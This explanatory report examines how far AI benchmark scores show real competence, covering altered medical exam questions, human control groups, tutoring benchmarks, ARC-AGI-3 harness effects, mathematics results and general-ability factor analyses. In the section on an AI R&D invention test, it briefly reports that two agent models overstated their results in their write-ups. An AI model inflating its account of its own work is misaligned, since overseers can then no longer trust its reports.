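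Afrasyab also had two independent clinicians judge 50 of the answers. One accepted 52% and the other 70%, while the four grading models accepted between 66% and 84%. Automatic grading may therefore make models look safer than clinicians would find them. The cuts were crude, though, and Afrasyab's own audit showed that 14 of the 33 shortened messages behind those 50 answers could still be answered.

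### Altered questions

Altered-question tests check whether a model can still answer a question after a change that leaves the required skill the same, whereas contamination tests check whether it has seen the question before. The best-known early example of an altered-question test is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They turned 100 primary-school word problems from a public set into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions. They scored much lower when the researchers added a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. The worst-affected model lost about 65 points and o1-preview lost about 17. These models are now long out of date, but the method has spread.

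In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested models up to GPT-5 on medical questions that come with images. When they removed the images from questions published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6%. On questions from *JAMA*, it fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%. Many of the *JAMA* questions therefore test reading more than image interpretation.

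Gu and colleagues then picked 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, although random guessing among five options would give 20%. They suggest that the models had learned which diagnoses tend to go with which questions, or had memorized some answers. That is plausible, but a doctor who had to guess might well beat 20% too, by picking diagnoses that often appear in journal quizzes. Without the images, the older GPT-4o got the lowest score, 3.4%, because it usually refused to answer, which was the most sensible response.

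Some of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. Shuffling the answer options lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points (ten questions) on the questions without images and raised it by 4.6 points (eight questions) on those with images. They treat the drop as a sign of shortcuts and attribute the rise largely to chance, but chance could explain both changes.

Gu and colleagues got their largest effect by swapping images. In 40 questions, they replaced the picture with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. This could be because the model had tied each question to its old answer, or because the new pictures were harder to read, which Gu and colleagues acknowledge is possible.

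Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made a simpler change. They replaced the right option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the correct answer. The technique comes from Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), who applied it in *None of the Others* to more than 13,000 general-knowledge questions in English and Spanish. Bedi and colleagues argued that a model that reasons through the medicine should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine has not changed.

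All six models that Bedi and colleagues tested did worse on the altered questions, with scores falling by between 9 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 38 points (Llama 3.3 70B). The researchers took this to mean that the models relied on familiar answer patterns, and concluded that they should work only in supporting roles under human supervision. That advice may well be right, but the experiment cannot show that pattern matching caused the falls, because the researchers did not test any people.

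### Why a human control is needed

Suppose a model scores 95% on a set of original questions and 79% on the altered ones. It has fallen by 16 points, which looks bad. Now suppose that doctors who take both versions score 84% and 72%, a fall of 12 points. The altered questions are evidently harder for everyone, and the part of the fall that is peculiar to the model is

(95 − 79) − (84 − 72) = 4 points.

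If the doctors' scores had instead fallen from 84% to 83%, the same calculation would give 15 points, and the case for pattern matching would be much stronger. The model's scores are identical in both cases, so they can't show by themselves whether it relies on pattern matching.

People do find such questions harder. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, cite a study by David DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the right answer. Pachai, in *Evaluating the use of ‘none of the above’ in multiple choice testing*, reports that the change made questions significantly harder in an experiment in an introductory psychology course with about 3,000 students a year. *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative* derives the same effect mathematically for idealized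 tests and notes that nearly all published experiments agree.

DiBattista's students lost 19.6 points. Subtracting this from the falls in the Bedi study leaves about 19 points for Llama 3.3, 17 for GPT-4o, −3 for o3-mini and −11 for DeepSeek-R1, so the two reasoning models lost less than the students did. The comparison is rough because the students answered different questions on a different subject and started from a lower score. Still, it shows how much the conclusion depends on how many points people would lose on the same altered questions, which Bedi and colleagues did not measure.

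Their results do support a comparison among the models. All six answered the same 68 altered questions, so the difficulty of the questions cannot explain why one lost 9 points and another lost 38. The models trained to reason step by step lost the fewest points.

For a human control, *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* (2024) could not use an examination in which "none of the above" was always correct, because people would soon notice the pattern. Pachai's experiment avoided this problem by making "none of the above" the right answer to only one of five experimental questions, which were scattered among ordinary ones. Each student took one of five versions of the test, and the change rotated between versions so that every experimental question appeared in every form. The same design with doctors and MedQA questions would give the missing figure.

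### Why a harder question is not proof of memorization

Many medical questions ask which option is "most likely" or "best", which means comparing the options with one another. For example, a question about a man with sudden chest pain might offer a heart attack, a torn aorta, a collapsed lung and heartburn, with a heart attack as the right answer. If "none of the other answers" replaces "a heart attack", one of the remaining three is still the most likely on the list, and a candidate who picks it has answered the question as written. Tam and colleagues give a similar example from biology, in which "an embryo" becomes the natural choice once "a fetus" is removed. The clinician's check in the Bedi study removed nearly a third of the questions, but judgements about the rest could still differ.

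Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on general-knowledge questions and found much smaller falls in scores in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. A model can calculate the answer to a mathematics question and find that it isn't among the options, whereas in business ethics it has to judge whether each option is good enough. If memorization were the main cause of the falls, there would be no obvious reason for mathematics scores to fall less.

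They also trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on questions in the new format. Its score on questions where "none of the above" was right rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its score on ordinary questions hardly changed. The model had not learned many new facts, so much of the original fall must have come from unfamiliarity with the format. But its score on questions where "none of the above" was wrong fell from 64.1% to 54.7%, which suggests it had partly just learned to choose that option more often.

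One way to separate memorization from difficulty would be to alter two sets of questions, one published before the model's training and one after. The model's score should fall more on the old questions if it relied on memory, and by about the same amount on both sets if the altered format is simply harder.

### Have the drops shrunk?

Afrasyab repeated the "none of the other answers" test on 100 MedQA questions with four models of 2026.

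| Model | Right with original options | Right when "none" is correct | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bedi and colleagues, spring 2025* | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 of 68 | 42 of 68 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 of 68 | 40 of 68 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 68 | 33 of 68 | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 | 38 |
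| *Afrasyab, 2026* | | | |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96 of 100 | 94 of 100 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94 of 100 | 88 of 100 | 6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 96 of 100 | 89 of 100 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92 of 100 | 82 of 100 | 10 |

The drops on this test have shrunk so much that the largest in 2026 is about the size of the smallest in 2025. The instructions may explain part of the improvement, because Afrasyab told the models that one option might say the answer was not listed. But Afrasyab counted "none" as correct on every altered question, whereas Bedi's clinician had rejected 32 questions out of 100, so some of the remaining errors may be defensible answers. Shuffling the options, which had worried earlier researchers, made almost no difference to three of the four models, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better with the options shuffled.

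The weakness persists on some sets of questions. When the correct option was removed from 200 MedMCQA questions, the same models chose a wrong answer 25% to 41% of the time, though they would have missed some of those questions in their original form. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) also reports substantial drops on Polish examination questions when no option is correct. When Afrasyab deleted the description of the patient from MedQA questions and offered "There is not enough information to answer this question" as an option, the models chose a diagnosis or treatment anyway on 10% to 20% of them. A doctor who did that with one patient in ten would be dangerous, but some of the models' choices were reasonable because a question can sometimes be answered from its options and last sentence alone.

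Nananukul and Kejriwal made a more drastic change in September 2026 by removing the answer options. A judge model then decided whether each written answer matched the key. The average score of their twelve main models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least 24 points. The two models with special medical training lost the most, 40.0 and 37.6 points.

Lucky guesses explain only part of this. If a model knows some answers and guesses blindly among four options for the rest, a score of 82.3% means it knows about 76%, so guessing accounts for roughly 6 of the 31 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score reflects skill at using the options. People use the options too, and students generally find it easier to recognize an answer than to produce one. Some of the questions also make no sense without their options, such as one that asks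 for "the true statement" about a child's molar.

The two conditions seem to have differed in other ways as well. Nananukul and Kejriwal report that the models read and wrote an average of about 2,180 tokens (words or parts of words) per question with the options and 690 without. Four short options can't account for that gap, so either the instructions were much longer in the multiple-choice test or the models reasoned more before they answered. Either could have raised the scores. The 31-point fall is a good reason not to read 94.7% on MedQA as the share of patients' questions that a model would answer correctly, but it doesn't measure how much medicine the models don't know. Nor does any of these tests show what happens when patients ask the questions themselves.

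### Answering school questions and teaching

In education, the gap between the test and the job is wider still, because teaching involves interpreting pupils' answers rather than answering the questions. Suppose a pupil writes 52 − 17 = 45. A model taking a mathematics test only has to produce the correct answer, 35. A tutor has to work out what the pupil did, and at least two mistakes lead to 45. The pupil may have taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column, which gives 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 1 = 4. Or the pupil may have borrowed a ten correctly to make 12 − 7 = 5 and then forgotten to reduce the tens from 5 to 4.

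A good tutor might therefore set 52 − 18 next. A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will write 46, while one who forgets to reduce the tens will write 44. Each needs different help. If a model responds to the earlier problem with "Not quite, the answer is 35", its answer is correct but doesn't show which mistake the pupil is making.

Two benchmarks test how well language models tutor. *MathDial* (2023), by Jakub Macina and colleagues, contains about 3,000 tutoring conversations between human teachers and a language model that played a pupil with typical misconceptions. The researchers found that the models of the time could solve the problems well but made poor tutors, because they gave incorrect feedback or revealed the solution too early. *MRBench* (2025), by Kaushal Kumar Maurya and colleagues, contains 192 conversations in which a pupil has made a mistake or is confused.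 People rated the replies of human tutors and seven models on eight qualities, including whether the tutor noticed the mistake, located it, gave useful guidance and avoided giving away the answer. GPT-4 was good at answering questions but tended to reveal the solution.

A model might behave this way simply because developers train it to be helpful, and most users want the answer. If so, an instruction or further training might correct the habit. But *MathTutorBench* (2025), also by Macina and colleagues, found that models specialized for tutoring tended to lose some of their ability to solve problems, which suggests that the correction can have a drawback. It also found that skill at solving problems did not translate directly into good teaching, and that tutoring became harder as conversations grew longer. All three benchmarks tested models that are now well out of date, so they show that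 a model's skill at solving problems can differ from its skill at teaching, but not how large the difference is in a model of late 2026.

Tutoring is also harder to grade than arithmetic. In a 2025 competition, teams built programs to judge tutors' replies in MRBench-style conversations. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 100, the best program scored about 72 for judging whether a tutor had noticed the mistake and about 58 for judging whether the guidance was good. A school that wants to know whether a model can teach subtraction would therefore still need teachers to read the conversations, and would need to test the pupils' subtraction afterwards.

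## Performance on unfamiliar tasks

A model that has seen an examination question in training may get some help even with an altered version. If a model succeeds at a task that appeared nowhere in its training, it can't have retrieved a stored answer, although it may have used stored methods, as people do. Unfamiliar tasks are therefore the most direct test of whether a model can do more than retrieve answers, and researchers obtain them in three main ways.

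Test designers can invent puzzles or games with their own rules. A program can generate thousands of these, but developers can run a similar program and train a model on millions of its puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened to its earlier grid puzzles, intentionally or not. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on its newest test, describes giving grids of numbers to Google's Gemini 3 without naming the test or explaining that each number stood for a colour. In its reasoning, the model still matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as the test does. Although each puzzle was new, the model had evidently been trained on others of the same type.

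Researchers can also test a model on material written after its training ended, such as the recent programming contests in the o1 evaluation. This method works in almost any subject, but the next model may train on that material.

Finally, they can use open research problems, which have no known answer, but they have to check that each problem really is open. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website that lists problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", but mathematicians had solved some of these problems years earlier. A model could appear to solve such a problem by recalling a forgotten paper.

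### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The Foundation's instructions tell a model only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, and how to submit a move.

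In a hypothetical game, one key moves a blue square to the left. The square stops at a grey wall, but when it touches an orange cell, a gap opens in the wall. The player guesses that the aim is to get through the gap and tries it, and the level ends. On the next level, a second orange cell closes the gap again. To do well, the player has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan a route, then revise all of this as the levels get harder.

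The designers excluded letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that general knowledge would be of little use. They also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. Random moves should almost never succeed, except in the easy opening levels.

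The score depends on the number of actions. If a typical successful human needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model's score for that level is

(*h*/*a*)²

up to a cap slightly above the human standard. If the human needs 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, since by then the level is worth only 4%. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so the score measures how much experience the player needs and ignores how much computation it uses.

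The human standard comes from about 500 members of the public, with ten people trying each game. The Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten finished each one. The standard for each level includes only people who completed it, so a model that matches it is as efficient as a typical successful player and more efficient than the typical person tested.

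When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

### One model with two scores

GPT-6 Astra's best score in September was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes information between a model and a test. ARC Prize ran both harnesses on the same private games, at six levels of reasoning effort. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The other harness, an adapter for OpenAI's own software, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories.

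| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

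A harness can raise a score by supplying human knowledge. Researchers built one by hand for a few of the public games. With it, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. The adapter, by contrast, contains no advice about the games. Astra worked out the rules itself in both set-ups, but in the standard one it lost any reasoning it had not written down.

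The standard harness gives a fairer comparison between models from different companies because they all work under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. The adapter score is a better guide to what a customer could get from the model and its software together. A hospital's records software might cut off old messages or discard the model's reasoning, and the model could then perform much worse than in the published test.

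Scores should also be compared on the same set-up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement in two months. The standard harness had also lowered Sol's score. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that OpenAI showed in July that preserving Sol's reasoning and compressing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

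Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. Smaller models are far behind, even some that do well on the older puzzles. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0% on the first version of the puzzles but 2.82% on the games, so a high score on one kind of unfamiliar task does not guarantee one on another.

When ARC Prize launched the test, it warned that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated the warning with Astra's results. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they are less complex than the real world. Keeping games private prevents a model from memorizing their solutions, but developers can still train it on thousands of similar games. Scores rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months, and outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from such training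 without knowing what the models trained on.

### Mathematics in 2026

*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from the research group Epoch AI, is the hardest part of a collection of original problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI. Epoch AI says that a typical problem in the collection takes a specialist several hours and that the hardest take days. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version.

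The problems were new when they were written, but OpenAI paid for the collection and has had access to many of them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* explains that the company could see 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems then in use, with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had withheld. Memorization would have produced the opposite pattern, so this is some reassurance, although the difference could be chance with so few problems, and GPT-5.4 is older than Astra.

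Solving open problems is better evidence that models are not just recalling answers. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with unreleased Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

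Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found a similar share, 21%, in the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. One might expect AI's share to be higher, because a computer can sometimes refute a claim about all whole numbers by finding a single exception by brute force, whereas a proof has to cover infinitely many cases.

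The models drew on earlier mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognized one of his favourite techniques in two of OpenAI's solutions. The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and wrote that the two problems could hardly have been further apart. The technique was probably in the model's training data, but its use on these problems was new. Applying a known technique to new problems shows broad competence, and human mathematicians do much of their work this way.

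These results don't show how often AI succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes without disclosing their failures, their costs or how much people helped. OpenAI did disclose that it had tried about 4,000 problems in October. By Leech and colleagues' figures, it fully solved 63% of the 372, or roughly 6% of the 4,000.

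Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models the same 68 Erdős problems, with one attempt and a $300 budget per problem. A computer checked every proof. Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Some models may have found arguments that they couldn't write in a form the computer could check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them by a stronger OpenAI model in the October release.

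Even a 3% success rate is remarkable on problems that experts have failed to solve, and one new proof is enough to show that a model can do more than recall answers. A proof checker rejects failed proofs automatically, but in a hospital somebody has to notice each wrong answer before it reaches a patient, so the success rate matters much more there.

### A training method that the models did not find

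In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of invention in a field that AI companies know very well, the training of AI models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how agents had to devise their own method for improving a model's training. The test compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. That method was published too late for the main models in the test to have seen it.

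The agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, and they had seen the method in training.

Lack of feedback can't fully explain this failure, since the agents could measure whether each idea worked. But each measurement took time and money, and nobody had told them which kind of idea to try. The standard was also demanding, because a published method is one of the attempts that succeeded, and many human researchers with the same budget would have found nothing as good. The result covers only two models and one hard invention, so it can't be used to estimate how often newer models would fail at others.

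### Earlier evidence of dependence on familiar text

Critics still cite two older papers as evidence that language models depend on familiar material. In one, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued that a system trained to predict words should do better when a task, or its correct answer, is common in written text. They tested this with ciphers that move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png", and with a shift of 2 it becomes "ecv". The two shifts are equally simple, but a shift of 13 is much more common online, and GPT-4 was much better at it. GPT-4 also decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

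The same group tested o1-preview a year later. It did far better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of tasks, but still made more mistakes when the correct answer was unlikely text.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 31 moves with 5 disks and 1,023 with 10. Beyond a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to zero, even when the researchers gave them the procedure for solving the puzzle.

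Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He pointed out that the models had to write out every move and could run out of space, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Models that failed to list the moves could write a short program that produced them. When Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated parts of the study later in 2025, Lawsen's objections explained only some of the failures. The models easily solved large river-crossing puzzles once the researchers removed the impossible ones, but they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks.

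Neither paper is evidence about the limits of models in late 2026. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, Astra built a maze solver for one game, added programs for fights and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. Lawsen had suggested this solution, and Astra used it on games that were new to it. The idea behind *Embers* may still be useful to hospitals, which could check whether a model does worse when a common disease is described in unusual words or when the correct diagnosis is rare.

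### What carries over to a clinic or classroom

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can automate a field only if they have enough knowledge of it and the field gives exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Astra's results weaken the case for the first condition, because the games require almost no specialist knowledge. They don't affect the second, because a game shows the player at once that a level is complete, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. A model might learn habits in such fields that are also useful where nobody can check the answer exactly, but success in games and mathematics cannot establish that.

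The games have hidden but fixed goals, so a good player can discover them. In medicine and teaching, people often disagree about the goal. An 85-year-old with a slow-growing cancer may want to avoid hospital, while her son wants every treatment available and her doctor is mainly worried about her heart. More exploration won't reveal which of them is right. A teacher may have to choose between finishing the syllabus and going back over fractions with six pupils who don't understand them.

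Feedback in medicine and education is also slow and hard to interpret. A patient who takes a blood pressure drug and has no stroke in the next ten years might have avoided one without the drug. A pupil who gets every fraction right on Friday may have forgotten the method by June. Mistakes and delays also matter more than in ARC-AGI-3, where nothing changes until the player acts and many of the games allow an undo, because patients can get worse while a doctor is thinking and a wrong dose can't be undone.

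In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and research planning, and judged the results by the standards they use for people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of 65%. This can't be compared directly with 99.9% on the games, but it shows that a model can score almost perfectly on a test of unfamiliar games and still fall well short on ordinary office work.

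Models are also getting better at learning from experience. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten plays of the same board game. A tutor needs to improve in a similar way over a term with the same pupil, though a pupil's progress is much harder to judge than the result of a game.

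### A test with a new disease

Hospitals could test a model on unfamiliar tasks by using a disease that doctors first described after the model's training ended. Epoch AI already makes this kind of check in mathematics by comparing each model's published training cut-off with the date someone first solved a problem. Medical testers would also have to search for earlier reports of the disease under another name. Otherwise, they might mistake a known disease for a new one, just as rediscovered proofs have been mistaken for new ones.

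The testers would give the model and a group of doctors the same short description of the disease, with web access for both or for neither. They would present real cases in stages, so that each participant had to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Some patients would have the new disease, some would have familiar diseases that look like it, and some cases would not yet contain enough information for a diagnosis. The testers could count the tests each participant ordered, much as ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, though they would have to give more weight to a biopsy than to a blood test.

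A laboratory test might later confirm the diagnosis, but decisions about treatment would need human graders. First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished results from mathematicians' own research, shows how this could work. In its second round, two or three experts reviewed each of 39 submissions without knowing who had written them, and could pass the work, fail it or ask for revisions. Hospital graders could use the same method and record where they disagreed. The main drawback, which Adamczewski and Bloom note, is that people have to repeat all this work for every new system.

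The model and the doctors would also diagnose a matched set of older diseases. If the model's accuracy fell much more than the doctors' between the old diseases and the new one, the model probably relied on what it had read about the old ones. The test would need a fair number of patients, because 80 correct diagnoses out of 100 would give a 95% confidence interval of 71% to 87%. Few new diseases produce 100 well-documented cases quickly, so researchers might have to pool patients from several hospitals or combine several newly described diseases.

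Teachers could run a cheaper version by inventing a way of writing numbers and teaching it to a class. They would collect the pupils' wrong answers and interview them about how they reached those answers. The model and some experienced teachers from elsewhere would then receive the rules and the wrong answers, identify each pupil's mistake and choose the next exercise. Since nobody has written about mistakes in that notation, the model could not rely on published examples, and the interviews would show whether it had identified the mistakes correctly.

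## Whether scores on different tests reflect one general ability

A hospital might want to use a model for fifty tasks but have time to test it on only five. Whether five are enough depends on how well performance on those tasks predicts performance on the rest. Psychologists have studied this question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a general ability, *g*, contributes to performance on all of them. The theory behind the ten-ability AGI score grew out of this research.

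Researchers express the tendency as a correlation. A correlation of 1 means that a score on one test gives the score on the other exactly, and a correlation of 0 means that it is no help. To look for a general factor in AI, they treat each language model as a test-taker and use a formula such as

*s*ᵢⱼ = *λ*ⱼ × *g*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the score of model *i* on test *j* minus the average score of all the models on that test. The model's general ability, *g*ᵢ, is a single number, the same for every test. The loading, *λ*ⱼ, is how many points the score on test *j* rises for each unit of general ability. The remainder, *e*ᵢⱼ, is the effect of everything else on the score, such as luck or extra training in the subject.

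### A worked example

The scores in this table are invented.

| Model | General ability | Medicine | Law | Mathematics | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 55 | 51 | 40 | 47 |
| B | −1 | 60 | 59 | 50 | 61 |
| C | 0 | 71 | 63 | 61 | 53 |
| D | 1 | 78 | 73 | 68 | 53 |
| E | 2 | 86 | 79 | 81 | 61 |
| *Average* | 0 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 55 |
| *Loading* | | 8 | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| *Variation explained* | | 99% | 99% | 99% | 28% |

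For model D in mathematics, the formula predicts 60 + 10 × 1 = 70. The real score is 68, so the remainder is −2. For model B in tutoring, the formula predicts 55 + 2 × (−1) = 53. The real score is 61, so the remainder is 8.

In real studies, researchers start with only the scores, and a program searches for the abilities and loadings that leave the smallest remainders. The correlations in the table show that the scores have a pattern to explain. Medicine, law and mathematics correlate with one another at 0.98 or more, and tutoring correlates with each of them at 0.45 to 0.55.

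General ability explains 81% of the variation on average across the four tests, but this is weaker evidence for a single ability than it seems. A school that ranked the models by general ability would put B fourth out of five, although B ties with E as the best tutor. Adding another examination like the first three would raise the average to about 85% without improving the prediction for tutoring.

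### The factor in real scores

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. After discarding near-copies, they kept 591 of 3,862 models. Across 12 tests, the average correlation was 0.73, and a general factor explained 66% of the variation. They note that in people the average correlation is 0.45 to 0.50 and the factor explains 40 to 50%. The models' scores on health topics correlated at 0.98 with their scores on law, business ethics and philosophy, so the two tests ranked these models almost identically.

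The comparison with people somewhat favors the models. Ilić and Gignac point out that their tests were long and that models don't get tired, which makes scores more consistent and correlations higher. All 12 tests used text, and none covered spatial ability or memory. Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflected intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has learned from its training.

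Later studies found similar patterns. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

But researchers do not always find just one factor. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's single factor with a 2023 study by Ryan Burnell and others that found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one large component and a borderline second one. Models that score high on the second are good at tasks that require acting on their own, but weak at vision and mathematics.

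### *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asked whether the factor had changed as the models developed. He collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. The models date from February 2019 to December 2025, from GPT-2 to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so his main analysis covers the 19 models with results on all of five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science). One factor explained 90% of the variation in these models' scores.

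Part of that 90% comes from progress over time, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2023 at nearly everything. When Krakauer predicted each score from the model's release date and analysed only what was left over, the figure fell to 77%. He also analysed models from the same period together.

| Period of release | Variation explained, four tests | Variation explained, five tests |
|---|---|---|
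| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3 models) | – |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | – |

Krakauer argues that scores on every test rose together until early 2024 because companies were all training larger models on more data. Then they began to specialize. Some built reasoning models, others gave their models extra training in programming, and tools such as code interpreters took over some of the routine work. He concludes that AI is moving towards a greater variety of abilities rather than towards AGI.

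The explanation is plausible, but Krakauer acknowledges that the samples are tiny. The rise depends on three early models and the final fall on four late ones. No second factor was statistically significant in his test in any period, and even 77% is far above the figure for people.

Saturation could also explain some of the fall. The average score on the five tests rose from 59% to 80% between the second period and the third. When most models are close to full marks, less of the variation in their scores comes from ability and more from luck and small quirks.

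Krakauer's evidence for trade-offs between skills is weaker still. Once he removed the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between tests became negative, and he infers that models partly trade one skill for another. But the five tests have nearly equal loadings, so the parts of a model's scores that the general factor doesn't explain must add up to roughly zero. A model that scores above the factor's prediction on one test must therefore score below it on others. With five tests and unexplained parts of similar size, this alone produces an average correlation of −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

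His conclusion about AGI doesn't follow either. A general factor describes how models differ from one another, not how good they are. If every model scored 99% on every test, there would be almost no variation between them and the factor would vanish. A group of very weak models could still have a strong general factor.

### Size, shared data and the workings of a single model

Differences in size could make language models' scores on different tests rise and fall together, even if improving one skill would not improve another. In a primary school, for example, the children who can jump furthest also tend to know the most words, because older children do both better, but practising the long jump won't improve anyone's vocabulary. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between general ability and a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), with most of the gain in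 ability below about 10 billion parameters.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) measured how much of the correlation between test scores model size can explain. The average correlation across 19 kinds of task was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted what size predicted. Size therefore explains a good deal of the correlation, but most of it remains.

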